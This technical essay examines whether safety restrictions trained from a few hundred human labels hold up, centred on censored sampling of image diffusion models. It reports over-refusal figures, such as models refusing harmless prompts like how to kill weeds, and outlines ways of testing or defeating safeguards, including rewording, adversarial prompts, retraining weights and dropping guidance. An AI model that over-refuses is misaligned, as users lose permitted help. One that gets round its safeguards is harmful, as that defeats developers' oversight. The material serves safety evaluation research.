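# How robust are safety behaviors learned from a few hundred human judgments?

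## What is being tested, and against what

A generative model is a program that produces text or images on request, and most can produce content their developers don't want. A content restriction is any behavior, trained into the model or added around it, that stops it from producing a defined kind of content. Some restrictions require very little human work. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) describes one for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. With the prompt "A photo of a human", 23.7 percent of the model's pictures contained prominent stray lettering, sometimes with no person at all. The researchers spent no more than five minutes marking about 600 pictures as acceptable or not, then trained a small network on those marks to steer the image model. The share of pictures with lettering fell to 1.24 percent.

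The stray lettering in the experiment was harmless, and nobody was trying to produce it. Other unwanted content may be something a user is determined to get. The 1.24 percent violation rate applies to a single picture from an ordinary prompt. If each picture independently carries that risk, a user who asks for 100 has about a 71 percent chance of getting at least one violation. The user could also reword the request, search for an input that makes the steering fail, or run the model without the steering network if they have its files on their own computer. The measured rate covers none of these cases. We need to find out whether a restriction taught with a small amount of feedback (roughly 50 to 1,000 human labels, preferences or example answers) still works in these cases, and whether alternatives that need more resources work better.

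### What counts as a human judgment

In the lettering experiment, a person gives each output a binary label, yes or no. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products collect the same kind of label. A binary label is quick to give, but it does not show the model what to produce instead. The total of roughly 600 labels can also mislead, because only 100 marked pictures with lettering, and Yoon and colleagues found that these examples of unwanted output mattered most.

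To give a preference, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape language models after their initial training, explains that the method is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But both answers may be wrong. If both contain disallowed content, the preference trains the model to favor the milder violation.

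An example answer is a prompt paired with the response the model should give, which for a restriction is usually a refusal. People do not always write these responses. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from an existing collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, and checked the responses by hand. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 general-purpose instructions. Training on 300 of the examples therefore uses 300 human approvals of machine-written text, which is closer to 300 binary labels than to 300 human-written answers. Lambert reports that machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones in example-based training, while the change is less clear-cut for preference data. Refusals from one model may also be narrower in style than the same number from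 many people.

### How the models produce text and images

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that during initial training, the model predicts hidden tokens in existing text. The training program measures how improbable the model rated the true token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

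Fine-tuning trains this finished model further on a smaller dataset. If the dataset contains example answers, the procedure is the same as before, and the tokens of a refusal become more probable after a disallowed request. If it contains preferences, developers commonly first train a reward model, a network that scores how acceptable an output is, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

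Both procedures use a few hundred examples to shift the model's weights, without writing in a rule about the forbidden subject. The effect on any other request depends on how similar that request is to the training examples in the model's internal representations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports measurements of this similarity during safety fine-tuning. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful stayed close together throughout, so refusals spread to the harmless ones. A developer who wants a restriction to survive rewording relies on the same effect to extend it from the training examples to reworded requests.

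Diffusion models, the kind behind Stable Diffusion, make pictures by removing noise. In training, the program adds random noise to captioned images step by step until nothing recognizable remains, and the model learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the text prompt at every step. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, point out that the training objective rewards likely images, whether or not people find them acceptable. The model can therefore produce violent or explicit pictures even when the prompt does not ask for them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the generation process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail, and developers can use an outside signal to steer the picture at any stage.

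### Where a restriction sits

Fine-tuning on human feedback and concept erasure both put the restriction into the model's weights. Concept erasure edits an image model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. *TEA* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Developers can train the model further, which takes a lot of computing and may spoil unrelated pictures, or they can calculate the edit directly, which takes less computing but leaves the model open to adversarial prompts.

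Guidance leaves the weights as they are. At each step of generation the program works out which small change to the half-finished picture would raise a classifier's or reward model's score, and adds it to the change the image model proposes. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard form, which with a strength setting λ reads:

guided direction = ∇ log p(z) + λ ∇ log p(y | z)

In this expression, z is the noisy picture at the current step and y is the label the developer wants, such as "acceptable". The first term is the model's direction toward likely pictures. The second points toward pictures that fit the label, and a larger λ gives it more weight. Yoon and colleagues used this method to remove the lettering, with a reward model trained on their 600 labels.

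A classifier filter is a model, separate from the generating model, that checks the prompt before generation or the output afterwards and blocks anything it classifies as disallowed. Lambert notes that chat services commonly run such filters. A refusal therefore does not necessarily come from the generating model's training. *SafeEditor* (2025) reviews further options for image services, such as rewriting the prompt before generation or editing the finished picture.

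Where a safeguard sits matters most once the model leaves its developer's computers. A company that serves a model over the internet can keep guidance and filters running for every user, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out. A restriction in the weights is included in the download, though anyone who has the weights can train them further.

### Three tests and the access they need

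Security researchers classify attackers by how much of the model they can access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like an ordinary customer of a chat service, while one with white-box access also has the model's weights and internal calculations.

In a paraphrase test, the tester requests the same disallowed content in different ordinary wording. This takes no skill and only black-box access to the model. A restriction that fails the test will also fail in normal use, without any attacker. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a careful version, in which the researchers build a set of rewordings with the same intent and record when the model switches between answering and refusing. The paper mainly studies harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, but the method works equally well for harmful ones.

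Adversarial prompts are inputs that someone has chosen or optimized to defeat the restriction. An attacker with black-box access has to try inputs and watch the results, while one with white-box access can calculate which changes to the input will help. Attackers can also construct a prompt on one model and use it on another, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial protection. The most informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defense being examined, because attacks made for other systems are easier to withstand.

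In the third test, the tester trains the model further and then repeats the original requests. This requires access to the weights or to a service for fine-tuning the developer's hosted model. The person doing the training need not be hostile. According to Lambert, much fine-tuning for applications starts from models that have already had extensive preference training, and a company adapting one to its business may not want to disturb its restrictions. The test has little meaning for a model restricted only by guidance or a filter, because its weights never held the restriction.

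### What an attack success rate measures

Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield disallowed content according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or, most often now, another language model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that an "attempt" in published attack success rates is generally a goal, such as one particular harmful request, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. In one comparison they examine, a new attack scored 89 percent and an established one 31 percent, but the new attack took the best of 392 sampled answers to each request and the established one took a single answer. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time on one try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison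 could not establish which attack was stronger. In their own experiment, they sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with a reputation for caution. With no attack other than this repetition, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once.

That figure also has a weakness, which they discuss. The 160 requests came from an earlier study's collection of harmful prompts, but some are plainly innocent, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps, and answering those is not a failure.

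The judge introduces errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, the rate that researchers should expect to measure is:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. Judge errors distort the results more when restrictions are strong and successes are rare. If the true rate is 1 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 5 percent of failures will report nearly 6 percent, mostly from wrongly flagged failures.

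Real judges can be much worse than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of widely used automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, most of them produced under attack, from four open models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their mistakes did most to inflate the success rates of attacks that generate many candidate answers, since every extra candidate is another chance of a false alarm. But the sample was hard, because people labeled only answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. It therefore left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right, as well as any harmful answers that the first judge had missed. The result is a good reason to distrust high attack success rates from automated judges, but it is weaker evidence of how often those judges err overall.

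### What a low rate can cost

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, is therefore the other half of any result. Bianchi and colleagues give the example "How can I kill weeds?", which a model with too much safety training may decline to answer. The two rates do not simply trade off against each other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). Four of the models show how far apart the combinations lie on one set of test prompts, with no attack applied:

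| Model | Harmful prompts that drew unsafe content | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata (7B) | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without heavy over-refusal, though heavy over-refusal is common with small safety sets. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuning on refusals brought two models to a defense success rate above 90 percent, but they also refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The harmful-compliance figures are less certain than the over-refusal figures, because Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two automated judges agreed well about over-refusal and much less about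 harm.

Image models seldom refuse in words, and the comparable side effect is a loss of quality or variety. *Generative Models* notes that guiding a model toward a label makes its pictures match the label better but also makes them more alike. Lamba and colleagues also point out that a generator optimized hard against a reward model may find images that score well through some quirk of that model but look no better to people. Yoon and colleagues got their 1.24 percent by having people label 500 generated pictures in each of five trials, which took several times as many labels as teaching the restriction had. They judged the variety of the remaining pictures only by eye, so they have no figure for any variety lost to the steering.

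## Theory: what a few hundred labels can establish

### How much information the labels carry

A binary label carries at most one bit of information, so the roughly 600 labels behind the lettering restriction carry at most about 600 bits. The true total is lower because the answers were uneven. With 100 of the 600 labels marked "unacceptable", the average label carries about 0.65 bits and the whole set about 390 bits, roughly the size of 50 characters of plain text.

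That is far too little to describe what lettering looks like. But Yoon and colleagues' reward model started as ResNet18, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. They found this pretraining essential for the lettering task. The new labels only had to select one of the many distinctions the network could already make. The restriction's effect on pictures unlike the 600 depends mostly on those older distinctions, which nobody chose with the restriction in mind.

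The limit of one bit per label holds on average, but a single label can sometimes provide more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that one label can identify the right rule among many. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them marks a certain picture as unacceptable. If a person then marks that picture unacceptable, the label rules out the other 1,023 rules, a gain of 10 bits. The learner gives this label only a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the expected gain is far below one bit. A few examples can therefore be enough when the model already has a small set of candidate rules that includes the right one.

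### What pretrained models need to be told

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use a model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, weight changes or a prompt. With a 4,358-bit program, the open language model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. None of the pretrained models tested scored above 30 percent without such a program. The true complexity could be lower, since nobody can prove that a program is the shortest.

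Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers (208 bits) and raised another open model's score from 76 to 91 percent on the same problems. Their training scored the model's own attempts as right or wrong. When they trained the same 13 numbers on example answers, the model reached only 83 percent. They suggest that a right-or-wrong score carries little information, but all of it concerns the task. An example answer carries much more, including details of wording, and training does not separate the details that matter from those that don't. If so, 300 written refusals hold much more information than 300 binary labels, but part of it concerns phrasing.

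*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of an ability the model already has, while teaching a new one to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. Models can store a lot of such prior knowledge. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits.

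None of these experiments taught a model to refuse anything. A small update also doesn't imply that little feedback is needed, because training the 13 numbers took three passes through about 7,500 problems. The results make it plausible that a few hundred labels can switch on a restriction if the model already represents the restricted category, as it probably does for lettering or violence. If the developer's rule doesn't match a category the model already represents, the model has to learn the distinction from the labels, and a few hundred may well be too few. A restriction that takes few bits to add might also take few to remove, which retraining experiments test directly.

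### A guarantee for ordinary use

Learning theory offers a standard way to turn a number of labels into a guarantee. Suppose the learner has a fixed list H of candidate rules, each of which sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, and picks one that agrees with all m labels. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of outputs will agree with m randomly drawn labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad rule on the list survives is then at most |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have:

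m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 600 labels and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an error below 1 percent only if the list has no more than about 20 rules. For an error below 5 percent, the list can have about 5 × 10^11 rules, still few enough that 39 bits can single out any one of them. The 13 numbers in the math experiment could take 2^208 combinations of values. If a learner chose freely among that many rules, 600 labels would guarantee only that its error is below about 25 percent.

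The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It treats every rule on the list as equally plausible, but a pretrained network strongly favors some rules over others and may do much better than the condition guarantees. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for fine-tuned language models, with the compressed size of the weight update in place of ln|H|. By compressing the updates heavily, the paper guarantees accuracies within 6 to 11 percent of the measured ones on tasks such as math and programming. Those tasks had far more than a few hundred prompts, however. For an update trained on 600 prompts, the paper's formula guarantees an accuracy about 36 percentage points below the measured one, even if the update is compressed to 208 bits.

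Both guarantees assume that test cases come from the same source as the training cases. An attacker violates this assumption by deliberately searching for inputs on which the rule is wrong. An error rate of 1 percent on ordinary outputs does not limit how easily someone can find those errors. Guidance can also undermine the assumption without an attacker, by steering the image model toward outputs that the reward model misjudges. Zhu and colleagues can extend their guarantee to a different source of prompts, but only with a labeled sample from that source.

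An average error can also hide a gap in coverage. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the coupon collector's problem. If a category has n equally common kinds, and the learner must see each kind at least once, it needs about n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples. For 100 kinds of disallowed content, that is about 519 examples. With 100 examples, the number of pictures with lettering in the lettering experiment, the learner would see about 63 of the 100 kinds on average. The calculation assumes that learning about one kind doesn't help with another, which is too pessimistic for a pretrained model. Even so, incomplete coverage may be one reason why the examples of unwanted output mattered most in that experiment.

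### The extra cost of withstanding an attacker

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many more examples a classifier needs if an attacker may alter every input slightly. They worked with a deliberately simple source of data, the Gaussian model. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs scatter around a center, which is θ for one class and −θ for the other:

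x ~ N(yθ, σ²I), with ‖θ‖ = √d and σ proportional to d^(1/4)

Here σ is the random spread of each number, and it is much larger than the typical difference between the classes. Because the class can be identified from all d numbers together, though not from any single one, one labeled example is enough to learn a classifier that, with high probability, errs on at most 1 percent of ordinary inputs.

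Now let the attacker shift each number by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for shifts within a suitable range, the number of examples n needed to withstand this lies between two limits:

c × ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ × ε²√d

The constants c and c′ do not depend on d. Below the lower limit, every learning method errs on about half of the attacked inputs, which is no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, the gap between ordinary and robust learning therefore grows roughly with √d. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, so √d is about 890. Because the constants are unknown, this figure can't be used to predict the gap for real pictures.

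In the proof, a few examples give so little information about the center θ that every entry of the best estimate is small. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other, which makes the two classes look alike to anyone who knows only those examples. The attacker needs the training data but not the classifier, and the same shift works against every classifier that someone could train on that data.

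The result depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made only of +1s and −1s, where rounding each number to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1. A single example is enough for both ordinary and robust learning on these inputs. In experiments on photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. On black-and-white handwritten digits, however, adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data it needed.

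Later work extended and qualified the result. In *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), Dan and colleagues found tight limits for the same two-class problem, however one measures the size of the attacker's shift. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) calculates the exact minimum error for a more general version and notes that Schmidt and colleagues deliberately chose a low-noise setting.

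### Whether pretraining can pay that cost

In the most important reply, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the extra examples required for robustness in the same Gaussian model need no labels. A first classifier learns from the few labeled inputs and guesses labels for a large unlabeled pool. A second classifier, trained on those guesses, withstands the attack with only as many human labels as ordinary accuracy requires.

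They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labeled training photographs. Adding 500,000 unlabeled photographs raised accuracy from 55.4 to 62.5 percent under the strongest attack they tried. On the house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with true ones gained at most one more point, so human labels were not the main shortage. But when they used the same 500,000 photographs without training the classifier against altered inputs, it scored 96.4 percent on ordinary pictures and zero under attack.

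This matters for a model taught with 600 labels because pretraining also supplies a huge amount of data not labeled for the restriction. The lower limit applies to methods that must work for nearly any center θ, and Schmidt and colleagues note that it might not apply to a learner with prior information about the right θ. Their theorem therefore does not prove that 600 labels are too few for a robust restriction. But the zero in Carmon's experiment is a reason not to conclude that they are enough, because a large amount of data may add nothing to robustness if training never includes attacks.

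The kind of attack also limits the comparison. In the Gaussian model, the attacker slightly changes every number in the input. A person rewording a request replaces whole words, and a customer of a guided image service controls the prompt but not the half-finished picture that the reward model scores. The theorem applies most directly to a network that checks pictures an attacker can edit.

### Testing for rare failures

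Since theory gives no useful guarantee at this scale, the developer has to measure the failure rate. Suppose a tester makes 500 independent attempts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.6 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.6 percent. When no attempt produces a failure, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

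The error bar that most evaluations report would be useless here because it shrinks to zero when no failure occurs. It is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N), where r is the observed failure rate and N is the number of attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends two replacements, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian calculation, which both allow for failures that the test missed. For 500 attempts without a failure, the Wilson interval extends to 0.76 percent, slightly above the earlier figure because it divides its 5 percent risk of error between the two ends.

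A low rate per attempt can still mean frequent failures for a persistent user. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24% | 12% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6% | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

At the 1.24 percent violation rate measured for lettering, a user who generates 56 pictures has about a 50 percent chance of getting at least one violation. Even the tester who saw no failures in 500 attempts cannot rule out a 45 percent chance of at least one failure over 100 pictures. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the failure rate per picture has to be about 0.05 percent, and demonstrating such a rate takes roughly 5,800 attempts without a failure. Judging those outputs would require almost ten times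 as many human decisions as the 600 used to train the restriction.

### Many samples from a few prompts

These calculations count independent attempts, and testers often reach a large number by sampling many outputs from each of a few prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a measured score into two parts. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance is:

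(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on which prompts the tester chose, so only more prompts can reduce it. In Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, the error likewise depends on the number of prompts once each prompt has enough samples.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(K − 1), where K is the number of samples per prompt and ρ measures how similar the outcomes for one prompt are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). If 500 attempts without a failure consist of 50 samples from each of 10 prompts and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 85 independent attempts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6 to about 3.5 percent. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 10, and the limit is 26 percent. A test without failures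 cannot show the value of ρ, because every outcome is the same.

Rewordings of one request pose a similar problem. Miller found that accounting for related questions nearly doubled the standard error on a math test that repeats its questions in many languages, and tripled it on a reading test with several questions about each passage. A paraphrase test with 20 versions of each of 25 requests is therefore closer to a test of 25 requests than of 500, unless results vary widely between versions of the same request. Correcting for such grouping also requires enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50.

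Repeated sampling is still the right way to measure what happens when a user keeps asking for the same thing. All the lettering pictures came from a single prompt, each from fresh noise, so 71 percent is a reasonable estimate for a user who repeats that prompt. For estimating results on other prompts, the 2,500 test pictures count as only one sample because they share a prompt.

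## Image models restricted with minutes of human feedback

The lettering experiment is one of five that Yoon and colleagues ran with a method they call censored sampling. Each starts with a trained diffusion model that makes both acceptable and unacceptable pictures, and the aim is to suppress the unacceptable ones without retraining the model. Most of the tasks needed a few minutes of labeling, whereas earlier researchers had used between 1,000 and 27,000 examples to fine-tune large diffusion models.

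### The target of censored sampling

Let p_data(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and let r(x) be the probability that a person would label that picture acceptable. Censored sampling aims to draw pictures from a new distribution:

p_censor(x) ∝ p_data(x) r(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The method multiplies each picture's original probability by r, so a picture with r = 0.9 keeps most of its probability and one with r = 0.01 keeps a hundredth. It then scales all the probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. This makes unacceptable pictures rarer, but the model can still produce them, and the acceptable pictures do not improve.

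How rare they become depends on the original model as well as on r. Suppose a share m of the original pictures is unacceptable, and r averages a on those pictures and b on the acceptable ones. If the method hits its target exactly, the new unacceptable share is:

m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

In the lettering task, m was 23.7 percent and the final share was 1.24 percent, which is consistent with an average score about 25 times lower for pictures with lettering than for the rest. If a user asks for lettering and 95 percent of the original model's pictures for that prompt contain it, the same average scores would leave lettering in about 43 percent of the restricted model's pictures. This is not a prediction, because real scores would differ on such pictures, but it is a reason not to apply a low rate from a prompt that never asked for the content to a prompt that does.

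The program cannot calculate p_censor for every possible picture, so it steers each denoising step instead. At step t, the image model estimates the noise ε_θ in the half-finished picture X_t. Censored sampling replaces that estimate with:

ε̂ = ε_θ(X_t, t) − ω √(1 − α_t) ∇ log r(X_t)

Here α_t rises from near 0 for almost pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, and ∇ log r is the direction in which small changes raise the score fastest. The program removes the estimated noise from the picture, so subtracting this direction from the estimate pushes the picture toward higher scores. The weight ω, which the researchers set between 1 and 5, controls the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1 the results should roughly follow p_censor. A larger ω acts roughly like raising r to the power ω, which suppresses low-scoring pictures more strongly.

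A reward model trained on clean pictures gives poor directions for noisy ones. For two of the tasks, Yoon and colleagues trained the reward model on noisy copies of the labeled pictures. For the other three, the program first estimates the finished picture and scores the estimate:

X̂_0 = (X_t − √(1 − α_t) ε_θ(X_t, t)) / √α_t

This made it possible to start from an ordinary pretrained classifier, but there is no proof that the results follow p_censor. Recurrence and backward guidance strengthened the guidance further. Recurrence adds noise back after a step and repeats the step, four times in these experiments. Backward guidance makes a few small changes to the estimated finished picture to raise its score directly. Both need more computation but no more labels.

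### Getting more from few labels

When unwanted pictures are in the minority, most labels go to acceptable ones. The researchers dealt with this by training five reward models. Each received all the unwanted examples and an equal number of acceptable ones, drawn at random from the larger pool. The final score is the product of the five:

r(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × r₃(x) × r₄(x) × r₅(x)

A single low score makes the product low. If four models give a picture 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the product is about 0.03.

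Multiplying the reward models also strengthens the guidance, and five identical models would make it five times as strong. The researchers therefore gave single reward models five times the guidance weight in their comparisons, and the ensemble still did better. In the lettering task, the ensemble left lettering in 3.86 percent of pictures, compared with 7.10 percent for one of its five members and 7.95 percent for a single model trained on all the same examples. Adding recurrence lowered the ensemble's rate to 1.24 percent.

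The five models learn from the same unwanted examples and, in three of the tasks, start from the same pretrained weights, so they probably share blind spots. If the examples lack some kind of unwanted picture, all five models may score it highly. The ensemble therefore protects better against chance errors than against someone who searches for such pictures.

The ensembles are also trained to be cautious. An error on an acceptable picture counts between a fiftieth and a tenth as much as an error on an unwanted one. With a weight α on acceptable pictures, the ideal score for a picture that is acceptable with probability p is αp / (αp + 1 − p) instead of p. At α = 0.1, a picture with a 90 percent chance of being acceptable should score only 0.47. The r that steers the model is therefore stricter than the r in the definition, and the method gives up some acceptable pictures to avoid unwanted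 ones.

For one task, in which most of the original pictures were unwanted, Yoon and colleagues labeled pictures in several rounds instead. The image model had learned the category "tench", a fish, largely from photographs of anglers holding their catch, and 68.6 percent of its tench pictures contained a human face. The researchers trained a reward model on 10 pictures with faces and 10 without. They then generated new pictures with the guidance on, labeled another 10 of each kind, and retrained the reward model on all the pictures labeled so far. The share with faces was 17.8 percent after one round, 7.5 percent after two and 2.2 percent after three. Recurrence and backward guidance reduced it to 1.0 percent.

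When the researchers collected all 60 labels from the unrestricted model at once, the share was 6.8 percent, about three times the 2.2 percent they got by collecting the same number in rounds. Later rounds are more informative because they supply examples that the current reward model gets wrong. This resembles adversarial training, except that the failures come from random sampling rather than a deliberate search.

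Each round also takes more human work as the restriction improves. To find 10 pictures with faces, a person has to look through about 56 pictures when 17.8 percent of them have faces, 133 when 7.5 percent do, and 1,000 when 1.0 percent do. This is why the researchers did not use rounds where unwanted pictures started in the minority.

### Results on five tasks

All rates in the table are averages over five trials of 500 pictures each, or 1,000 each for faces.

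| Unwanted content | Labels for training | Human time | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | about 100 (10 unwanted) | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 unwanted, total not reported | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish | 60 (30 unwanted) | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
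| "Broken" pictures of bedrooms | about 900 (100 unwanted) | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stray lettering in pictures of people | about 600 (100 unwanted) | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The bedroom task used the most labels and had the smallest reduction, about ninefold. A crossed seven differs from a plain one by a single stroke, but a "broken" bedroom could have any of seven faults, including misshapen beds, crooked walls and excessive brightness. This fits the earlier point that a few examples may not cover every kind of unwanted output. Most content rules that matter in practice, such as a ban on violent pictures, are closer to the bedroom task because they also cover many kinds of image.

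The bedroom task also shows that the labels alone are not enough. Yoon and colleagues repeated it with a reward model that started from random weights. The model fitted its training labels, but on new pictures it correctly classified only 71 percent of the broken bedrooms and 43 percent of the acceptable ones, an average not far above guessing. Guidance with this model left 15.7 percent of pictures broken, no better than the original 12.6 percent.

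Unwanted examples can come from outside the image model. In a second version of the watermark task, the researchers used 30 screenshots from the stock-photo company's website and reduced the rate to 1.4 percent, compared with 0.76 percent for generated examples. A developer could use this approach for content that the model produces too rarely to collect. The result is modest evidence that the restriction does not depend on quirks of particular generated pictures, although the screenshots showed the same watermark.

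The researchers labeled the pictures themselves, for both training and evaluation. Their definitions were clear but sometimes narrow. A church picture counted as watermarked only if it showed one company's logo or web address, so the 0.76 percent figure leaves out other companies' marks.

### Guidance and rejection with the same reward model

A reward model can also be used as a filter that discards finished pictures scoring below a chosen threshold. Yoon and colleagues compared this method, called rejection, with guidance on two tasks. With the face model from the first round of labeling, rejection left faces in 32.0 percent of the accepted pictures at a threshold of 0.5 and in 29.8 percent at 0.8. Guidance with the same model left faces in 17.8 percent of pictures.

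The filter accepted 28.2 percent of all pictures at the lower threshold and 25.5 percent at the higher one. It follows that the lower threshold discarded about 39 percent of the pictures without faces and passed about 13 percent of those with faces. The higher threshold still passed about 11 percent of the pictures with faces. Most of the faces the filter missed therefore had high scores, and a stricter threshold could not fix that. Guidance may have done better because it changes a picture while it forms, whereas the filter only chooses among finished ones.

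For bedrooms, the comparison was closer. Rejection at the lower threshold discarded a quarter of all pictures and left 4.16 percent of the rest broken. At the higher threshold, it discarded 44 percent and left 2.30 percent broken. Ensemble guidance alone did worse than both, with 4.56 percent broken, but adding recurrence and backward guidance cut this to 1.36 percent. So guidance is not always the better use of a reward model, and part of its advantage comes from extra computing.

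A service could also filter the guided images. Using the same reward model for both steps would add little, because guidance has already raised that model's scores. A separately trained filter would be more likely to catch the remaining errors.

### Attacks on guidance

Four of the five image models take no text prompt, and Yoon and colleagues used only one prompt for the fifth, Stable Diffusion. Their paper and its appendices contain no paraphrase tests, adversarial prompts or other attempts to obtain the unwanted content. That content was also mostly harmless. Faces come closest to a real concern, because an image model can memorize people from its training photographs and a reverse image search might identify them. The paper mentions unrequested nudity as a reason for such work, but none of the tasks tests it.

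Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the guidance, so attacks on the guidance matter only where a provider applies it for every user.

In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method in that situation. Their "safe data guidance" also estimates the finished picture at each step and follows the direction that raises its score, but the score comes from existing networks instead of a reward model trained on a few labels. They used a ready-made detector for nudity and CLIP for violence. CLIP is a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, in this case a short description of violent content.

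Safe data guidance resisted both kinds of adversarial prompt well in a test with 295 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence, which earlier researchers had published and which need only black-box access. But it lowered the quality of ordinary pictures. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and its pictures matched their captions least well among the ten safeguards compared.

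A small artificial example in the same paper suggests a reason. It is a two-dimensional problem for which Na and colleagues could calculate the correct restricted distribution. Guidance reached that distribution when the score was proportional to the true probability of being safe, but pushed samples to the wrong place when the score only ranked points in the right order. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels, with a loss that deliberately favors caution, probably also gives scores that are not proportional to the true probability.

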